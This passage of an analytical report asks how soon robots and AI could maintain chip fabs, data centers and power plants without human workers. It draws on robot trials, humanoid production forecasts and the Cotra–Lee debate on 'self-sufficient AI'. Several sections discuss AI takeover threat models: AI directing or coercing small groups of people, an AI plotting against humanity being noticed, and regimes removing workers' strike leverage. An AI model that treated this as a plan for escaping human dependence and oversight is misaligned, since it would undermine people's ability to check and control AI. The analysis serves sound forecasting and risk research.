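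A technician or engineer still operates Dextro. At its launch, it worked with only two series of Lam's etching machines, though Lam planned to add others in 2025. A typical fab has hundreds of machines, from many manufacturers, that need regular, complex maintenance. People still open most of these machines, replace pumps and valves, realign parts and search for the cause of unfamiliar faults. Dextro also makes it easier to replace a technician who is skilled at one repetitive job, but it helps much less in replacing an engineer who works out why a machine stopped.

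### Samsung's plan came before the strike threat

Samsung's plans are more ambitious than Dextro. Saleem (2026), in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, links the company's drive for automation to the bonus dispute of May 2026. Automation might well weaken the union, but the dispute can't be the origin of the plan:

- By March 2020, Samsung's chip division had set up a center to build AI-run factories, according to Lee, in *Samsung Electronics Establishes Data IT Center*.
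- In January 2024, SemiMedia's *Samsung plans to achieve full automation in fabs by 2030* (2024) relayed reports of a target for fully unmanned fabs. Samsung's workers held their first strike six months later.
- When Lam launched Dextro, a Samsung vice president called it a milestone in the company's "journey to the autonomous fab," according to The Robot Report.
- On March 1, 2026, Samsung announced that it would turn all its factories into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030.

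In March, Samsung (2026) said it will use AI to coordinate production, predict maintenance needs and improve repairs. It is also gradually introducing humanoid and specialized robots to run production lines, move materials and assemble products. The plan covers phones and appliances as well as chips. Samsung did not say that the factories will have no workers, despite headlines about unmanned fabs.

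Samsung's data-sharing platform would mainly automate diagnosis. Saleem, citing the South Korean newspaper ETNews, reports that about 60 partners have joined, most of them equipment suppliers. DIGITIMES's *Samsung said to open fab data to suppliers in AI factory push* notes that ETNews cited industry sources, so the number does not come from a public statement by Samsung. If suppliers received live data from inside the fab, Samsung would need fewer visits from their field service engineers. It would still rely on the suppliers, which could stop reviewing the data as easily as they could recall their engineers.

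A strike threat could still speed up an existing plan to automate. Silver found that car manufacturers responded to waves of labor unrest partly by automating. Samsung now knows its workers can threaten production during a shortage, so each robot is worth more to the company than the wages it saves.

However, the settlement may weaken another reason to automate. Saleem reports that the special bonus runs until 2035, provided that annual profit passes 200 trillion won at first and 100 trillion won from 2029. The bonus is a fixed share of profit. If that share does not depend on the number of workers, replacing half the chip workers would not reduce the total Samsung pays in bonuses. It would double the payment to each remaining worker, so those who expected to stay might welcome robots.

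Money can speed up some parts of the plan more than others. Samsung can buy more computers for process control now, but it can't yet buy a robot that repairs every machine in a fab. A strike gives Samsung a reason to fund the research, which could take years to produce anything useful.

### Power plants that run without anyone there

Many dams, wind farms, solar parks and battery sites already operate with nobody on site. Staff in a distant control room start and stop the equipment, and a crew visits when something breaks. Nuclear stations have to keep qualified operators on shift, and most large gas and coal plants still keep them on shift too.

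Robots have also taken over some inspection. Drones photograph power lines and wind turbine blades, four-legged robots walk around plants reading gauges and looking for hot spots, and small crawlers can examine the inside of a generator without anyone taking it apart. A few robots do repairs. Some climb wind turbines to sand and recoat blade edges while technicians control them from the ground. Chinese grid companies use robots on lift trucks to connect wires to live lines, which keeps workers away from the current but still requires a crew.

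Large repairs still depend on people. To overhaul a gas turbine, a crew lifts off the casing with a crane, removes worn blades, fits new ones and realigns the rotor. The job may take dozens of skilled workers several weeks. After a storm, line crews clear fallen trees, replace poles and rehang wires in places where no robot has worked before.

Robots have made slow progress even in places where people cannot safely go. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, a remotely operated device retrieved the first sample of melted fuel in November 2024, more than 13 years after the accident. The sample weighed less than a gram, out of an estimated 880 tonnes. An earlier attempt had stopped because workers had misordered the pipes that push the device. Radiation makes this work far harder than ordinary maintenance, but the slow progress shows that an urgent need and a large budget do not guarantee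 a capable robot.

Remote operation would help a regime withstand a strike by operators, because AI or a few loyal staff could watch many small plants from one room. It would help less if repair crews went on strike. Those crews' leverage would vary over time, though, since a gas turbine can often run for a few years between major overhauls. They could do the most damage by refusing an overhaul that was already due.

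### What humanoid robots add

Special-purpose robots need a different design for each job. A humanoid robot could in principle use the same doors, ladders and tools as a technician, so a regime would not have to rebuild its sites. Manufacturers, most of them Chinese, shipped somewhat more than 10,000 humanoids in 2025. Many went to laboratories, demonstrations and centers that collect training data, so the shipment count is a poor measure of how much useful work the robots do.

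Most robot models run for about two to five hours on a charge. This is a minor obstacle, because robots can work in turns and some can already change their own batteries.

Robots' reliability and hands are bigger problems. In one of the longest factory trials, the American company Figure had humanoids load metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Figure reported in November 2025 that they had loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours over 11 months. The forearm, which packs motors and wiring into a small space, was one of the parts that failed most. The robots also repeated a single task in the same place, whereas a technician might replace a fan and trace a leak on the same day.

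Hong and colleagues doubt that the human shape is right for data centers. Racks can be taller than a person, and technicians often struggle to get their fingers between the cables. A thin, purpose-built gripper can slide between the cables and gently move them apart. Humanoids may therefore be more useful for carrying spare parts, opening doors and doing odd jobs that no specialized machine has been built for.

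The newest laboratory tests measure how well AI can control robot arms, whatever body they are attached to. In *PICA* (2026), a small arm stacked blocks, tidied a desk and moved a toy-sized load such as a pepper. A fast AI model succeeded in 70% of 30 trials on its own, and in 93.3% when it could call on Astra, a larger and slower model. Together, the two models also acted 36 times as often as Astra did when it controlled every movement, so a robot may not have to choose between speed and careful reasoning.

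Longer tasks are much harder. *CARE* (2026) tested a two-armed robot on four multi-stage tasks. Teaching it to correct its own mistakes raised its average success rate from 30.8% to 50.0%. Robots do better at errands that require less dexterity. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites tests of a wheeled robot that carried things through a care home and a university building, opening doors and riding elevators.

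| Task | Success | Real-world trials | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseating a transceiver among other cables | 83.3% | 30 | Sarantopoulos and colleagues |
| Unplugging and replugging a cable with no others nearby | 76% | 48 | He and colleagues |
| Three simple tabletop tasks | 93.3% | 30 | *PICA* |
| Four tasks with several stages | 50.0% | 400 | *CARE* |
| Errands in two buildings | 88.6% and 80.0% | 79 and 40 | *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* |

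These tests differ too much to show which robot is best. Some used cheap arms, and a company with a large budget could probably do better. But a regime that relied on robots with success rates like these would still need people to finish a large share of the jobs.

### The last few percent

A repair fails if any essential step fails. If a robot completes each of *n* essential steps with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the repair with probability *p*ⁿ. A robot that is 95% reliable at each of ten steps finishes about 60% of repairs. At 99% per step it finishes about 90%, and it needs 99.9% per step to finish 99%.

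Trying again helps if the failures are random. A robot that succeeds on 76% of attempts would then have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in three. But if it fails because a connector is out of reach, it will fail on every retry too. The failures at the crowded edges of Microsoft's switch look more like this. Robots would then do the easy repairs and leave people with the hard ones, much as Bainbridge described in automated control rooms.

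Automation can also remove most of the work without removing the need for workers. Suppose replacing a cooling pump takes six steps of half an hour each:

1. Diagnose the fault.
2. Fetch a new pump.
3. Close the valves.
4. Remove the old pump.
5. Fit and align the new one.
6. Refill the system and restart it.

If robots do every step perfectly except the fifth, a technician's work on each replacement falls from three hours to half an hour. The regime then needs a sixth of the labor, but it still can't finish a replacement without a technician. Engineers sometimes call this the last-few-percent problem, where even a job that is 99% automated stops if nobody does the rest.

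In August 2023, a dip in the power supply tripped cooling units used by Microsoft's cloud service in Australia. The cooling had run automatically until then, but people had to restart it, and there were too few on site to do so in time, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft to create team dedicated to data center automation and robotics*. Temperatures rose, servers shut down and customers lost service. Microsoft then raised the night team from three people to seven, at least temporarily.

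The last few percent of repairs matter more for some equipment than for others. Suppose a data center has 10,000 servers that need 3,000 repairs a year, and robots complete 99% of them. If nobody does the rest, 30 servers (0.3%) will be out of service after a year, which a regime would barely notice. But if the shared cooling system needs 20 repairs a year and robots complete 99% of those, there is an 18% chance that at least one will go unfinished within the year. A single unfinished repair could stop the whole site if there is no backup. Robots could therefore end the leverage of server technicians long before they end that of the workers who maintain power and cooling.

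The robots need maintenance too. If each breaks down at random, once a year on average, and nobody repairs them, about 7 in 20 will still work after a year. Hong and colleagues recognize the risk that today's data center technicians could become robot technicians, and they favor small robots with shared parts because these are easier to fix.

Designers of orbital data centers have to take robotic maintenance especially seriously because they can't easily send a technician. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes standardized parts that dedicated machines and supervised robots could swap out, and visiting robotic vehicles that would replace broken robots. It lists robots that can recover other robots among the technologies engineers still have to develop. Even with them, the paper predicts that a gigawatt-scale system would need repair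 facilities and technical personnel.

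## Forecasts of when AI hardware could run without human workers

People, rather than robots, still do most repairs, and forecasters disagree by decades about how long that will last. In a January 2026 blog post, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, defined a milestone she calls self-sufficient AI. It means AI systems that, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they rely on, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Besides keeping the power on, such systems would have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers and chips, construct buildings to hold the chips, and eventually find substitutes for materials that ran out.

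Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten (by early 2036). In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance of it within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast was 50 years, and he saw a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

An earlier estimate, in Yamakawa's *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), was even longer. He listed 21 technologies that AI would need to survive on its own and concluded that developing them all could take more than a century, though much less with human help. This is weak evidence because he got his difficulty ratings by asking chatbots. He also suggested that people might deliberately delay these technologies to keep their bargaining power over AI.

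### Do robots lack brains or bodies?

Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots are not very useful yet, but they disagree about why. Cotra thinks the main problem is the AI that controls them, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing types of robot much more useful.

Lee would not be surprised if AI became clever enough within ten years, but he doubts that robot bodies will be ready, especially the hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't have the sensors to record what a hand feels, so AI has no touch data to learn from. Others reply that robots could combine different sensors, as self-driving cars use radar and lidar to make up for cameras that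 are worse than human eyes.

The history of remote-controlled machines somewhat supports Cotra. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people have handled radioactive material with mechanical arms since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Simple hands can evidently do a lot when a human mind guides them. But people also controlled the robots that made slow progress at Fukushima, so human intelligence can't always make up for a machine's physical limits.

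### Breakdowns and slow adoption

A robot with excellent hands would still be a poor substitute for a technician if it kept breaking down. Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days. He also says that six years before the debate, Starship's sidewalk delivery robots worked so well that he expected to see them everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects that the robots needed more engineering to be reliable, that people had to maintain them, and that deliveries earned little profit.

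Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that costs fall predictably as factories make more of a product, but he thinks reliability is much harder to predict. Ten years ago, the self-driving car company Waymo had software that handled 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Lee expects the move from a working humanoid prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable, easily repaired robots to take 10 to 20 years.

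Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to adopt robots faster than that, because they already automate as much of their work as they can and face less regulation than companies that sell to consumers. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay widespread use in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology worked.

Lee's point about cost is weaker for an AI-enforced regime than for a company. A company will not buy a robot that costs more than the worker it replaces, but a regime that feared a strike might. The robots would still need repairs, though. Suppose a regime replaces 1,000 technicians with 1,000 robots, each of which breaks down once a week and takes a person four hours to fix. The repairs would take 4,000 hours a week, so the regime would need about 100 full-time robot technicians.

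### What the machines would have to learn

Lee also thinks AI might lack the tacit knowledge to run a fab. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem.

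Cotra replies that companies could train AI on this knowledge before anyone disappeared, because automating the work would be profitable. She adds that AI might also become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questions whether automation would be very profitable, because he assumes that machines already do most of the routine work in a fab. Cotra answers that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, so anything that helps build and staff new fabs is valuable. Both may be right, because replacing the technicians in a working fab would add little to its output, but a shortage of experienced people can delay a new one.

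Trial and error is slow in chipmaking, no matter how clever the learner is. A wafer can take months to pass through a fab, and a mistake at an early step may cause a defect hundreds of steps later. Some defects appear only when the fab is running at full volume, so simulations can't find them all. New machines need weeks or months of testing, and concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. Fab operators would also test repair robots for a long time before relying on them, because fitting the wrong seal could damage a machine worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

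These delays would limit how fast advanced AI could expand chip production. They would matter less to a regime that wanted only to keep an existing fab running, because it could start with settings that already worked.

AI Impacts adds that an AI couldn't be sure of its skills until it had tested them, and that people would easily notice it practicing semiconductor manufacturing. This would be a problem for an AI plotting against humanity, but a government could test its robots openly, letting them run one production line while people ran the rest. The workers would then see that they were going to be replaced and might strike before the test was over.

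### Mines, telephone poles and the last few tasks

A fab depends on many other industries, and Collier asked how AI could automate all of them when most are much less profitable than chips. Lee's examples include mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables and crawling under buildings to connect them. The last few percent of these jobs would need people in many places. For instance, if a mineral comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there.

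Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over much of this work. She compares them with language models, which learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of examples. Robots trained on enough different physical tasks might likewise learn to do others they weren't specifically trained for.

Binder thinks growth would not slow much if a few tasks could not be automated. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. But the people doing those tasks could stop production by striking, unless the regime replaced them with some of the many others looking for work.

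### Why a regime could manage with less

An AI-enforced regime could stop depending on the workers who maintain its hardware long before AI became self-sufficient. Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency requires AI to keep growing with no human help. A regime might only want to maintain the computing hardware it already has, and it would still have millions of people to give orders to. Cotra writes that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still needing people for some physical tasks.

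In the debate, Cotra suggested a weaker milestone, in which AI directs 1,000 people who do unskilled physical work while wearing cameras and earpieces. Lee agreed that AI could direct people like this a decade or more before robots could do everything. He hoped the people would refuse, and he thought it would take tens of millions of them, not 1,000. Cotra explained that she was also imagining millions of robots, with people filling the gaps, but Lee still thought thousands of people would be too few.

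This arrangement would reduce expert engineers' bargaining power, but manual workers as a group could gain some because the regime would need more people to do physical work. Davidson and MacAskill's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes AI-directed human labor as the first phase of an "industrial explosion", a period of extremely fast growth in physical production, followed by robots that can build more robots. Binder also expects companies to compete for construction workers at first, and thinks more people might work in factories while the boom lasts.

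Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today, and Lee agreed, though neither had counted. The number depends heavily on how long the regime has to last and what it wants to do. If enforcement ran on 20 data centers, each with 550 staff like Microsoft's site at Mount Pleasant, the regime would need 11,000 people there, plus power station crews. To keep making advanced chips, it would also need many of TSMC and ASML's roughly 135,000 employees, and many more people at their suppliers. Most of Cotra's tens of millions would be further up the supply chain, in jobs such as mining, transport and construction, and a regime with good stockpiles might manage without them for years.

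Cotra argues that a takeover becomes easier once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, because a group that small might help willingly or someone could force them to. AI Impacts replies that the people with the necessary skills live all over the world and have different political views, so getting all of them to cooperate would be much harder than persuading a small, carefully chosen group. Both arguments could apply to the same regime, which might be able to coerce the 11,000 people in its data centers but not the engineers at a foreign supplier.

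### How many robots, and how soon

If robots could do maintenance, factories would still have to build enough of them. Estimates of current production differ a lot, even for the same six months:

| Source | Humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research (2026) | More than 22,000 worldwide |
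| Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* | More than 40,000 from China alone |

The highest figure comes from a Chinese industry group, which has an interest in making the sector look successful. Even so, humanoid robot shipments are clearly growing fast. Counterpoint found that they nearly quadrupled in a year and expects more than 50,000 in all of 2026. Morgan Stanley has raised its forecast for China from 14,000 at the start of the year to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026).

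To see what such growth could mean for maintainers, suppose that the world makes 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and that annual production then doubles at a steady rate. The table shows the year in which the total number built since the start of 2026 would pass three targets:

| Annual production doubles every | 100,000 robots | 1 million robots | 10 million robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
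| 12 months | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 |
| 24 months | 2027 | 2032 | 2038 |

This calculation makes several generous assumptions:

- Every robot can do maintenance work, which is far from true today.
- One robot replaces one worker. The founder of the Chinese manufacturer UBTech says humanoids in factories are only half as efficient as people, according to MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. But robots could work longer hours.
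- No robot wears out. This matters less than it might seem, because most of the robots would be new. With production doubling every year, a lifespan of only three years would not change any of the dates in the middle row.
- All the robots go to the regime. If it could get only a tenth of them, it would have 100,000 when the world had built 1 million, so in the middle row it would have to wait until 2030 instead of 2027.

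An error in the starting figure would make little difference. If factories were making twice as many robots in 2026 as assumed, they would reach each target about one doubling time sooner.

The growth rate matters much more, and forecasters disagree about it. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that shipments will pass 510,000 in 2030, growing by nearly 95% a year. That is close to doubling every year, but from a lower starting point. At that rate, the total would pass 10 million in 2034.

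*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI (Denain and Rivière, 2026), estimates that robot production doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025. Denain and Rivière doubt that this will continue, because production started from a tiny base and most buyers wanted robots for research or marketing. They think the parts most likely to run short are reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Factories currently make enough of these for about 500,000 humanoids a year. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China, and usually more than two years in the West.

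Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough, at the end of 2027, to do most manual work. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. For comparison, US fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold each year before the Second World War accelerated it, and 2.8-fold each year afterwards. The table's six-month row would require 12.8 million humanoids in 2030 alone, which is above their plausible range, while the yearly row would require 800,000, which is well below it.

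Their estimates assume that ordinary people run the factories, so progress could be faster if robots helped build other robots. Binder calculates from American industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. He expects a slower start because today's economy has few such robots and not enough machine tools to make them. But he expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of AI matching people at cognitive work.

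The time needed to produce robots would thus delay full self-sufficiency much more than it would prolong the leverage of workers who maintain a few important sites. A regime that needed 100,000 robots could probably buy them within a few years of robots becoming good enough. However, Chinese companies make more than 97% of humanoids, according to TechNode, so a regime elsewhere might come to depend on China instead of its own workers.

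### Which forecast is on track

Cotra would like someone to map everything that goes into producing and running AI, then track how many people could disappear without affecting it. She would also watch how fast robot hands improve and how well general-purpose robots cope with small changes around them. If robotics made no progress in the next couple of years, she would expect self-sufficient AI to take longer to arrive by this route. But she would not give up her forecast entirely, because she thinks extremely capable AI might invent something different, such as microscopic machines that copy themselves.

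Lee would watch how many humanoids companies make, what they can do, and how much they cost to buy and repair. He expects specialized robots to do most of the work alongside people, so he would take rapid growth in the number of humanoids as a sign that he was wrong. These measurements would help to tell the two forecasts apart:

| Measurement | What would favor Cotra's forecast | What would favor Lee's |
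|---|---|---|
| People needed to run a data center, fab or power station | Falls steadily toward zero | Falls by 95–99%, then stops falling |
| Work that humanoids do | More and more repair and construction | Mostly entertainment, research and simple factory tasks |
| Robot breakdowns | Rare, and other robots fix them | Frequent, and people fix them |
| Repairs by a robot under a skilled person's remote control | Succeed, which means better AI could do them too | Often fail, which means the body is the problem |
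| Faults that AI has not seen before | AI solves them after a few attempts | Experienced engineers still have to solve them |

Data from 2026 contradict Lee on the number of humanoids. Shipments passed 16,000 in the third quarter alone, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). But most of the growth came from robots that deal with the public in places such as parks and shops. Counterpoint found that in the first half of the year, more than 60% of humanoids went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, and only 13% to manufacturing. These figures show that companies can build humanoids quickly, but not that the robots could replace a maintenance crew.

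Cotra expects a period when nobody can be sure whether AI is self-sufficient, because people will still do a few tasks and it will be unclear how easily AI could replace them. A regime could test this by sending one data center's staff home for a month and seeing what broke, but the workers would have no equally safe way to find out whether a strike could still work.
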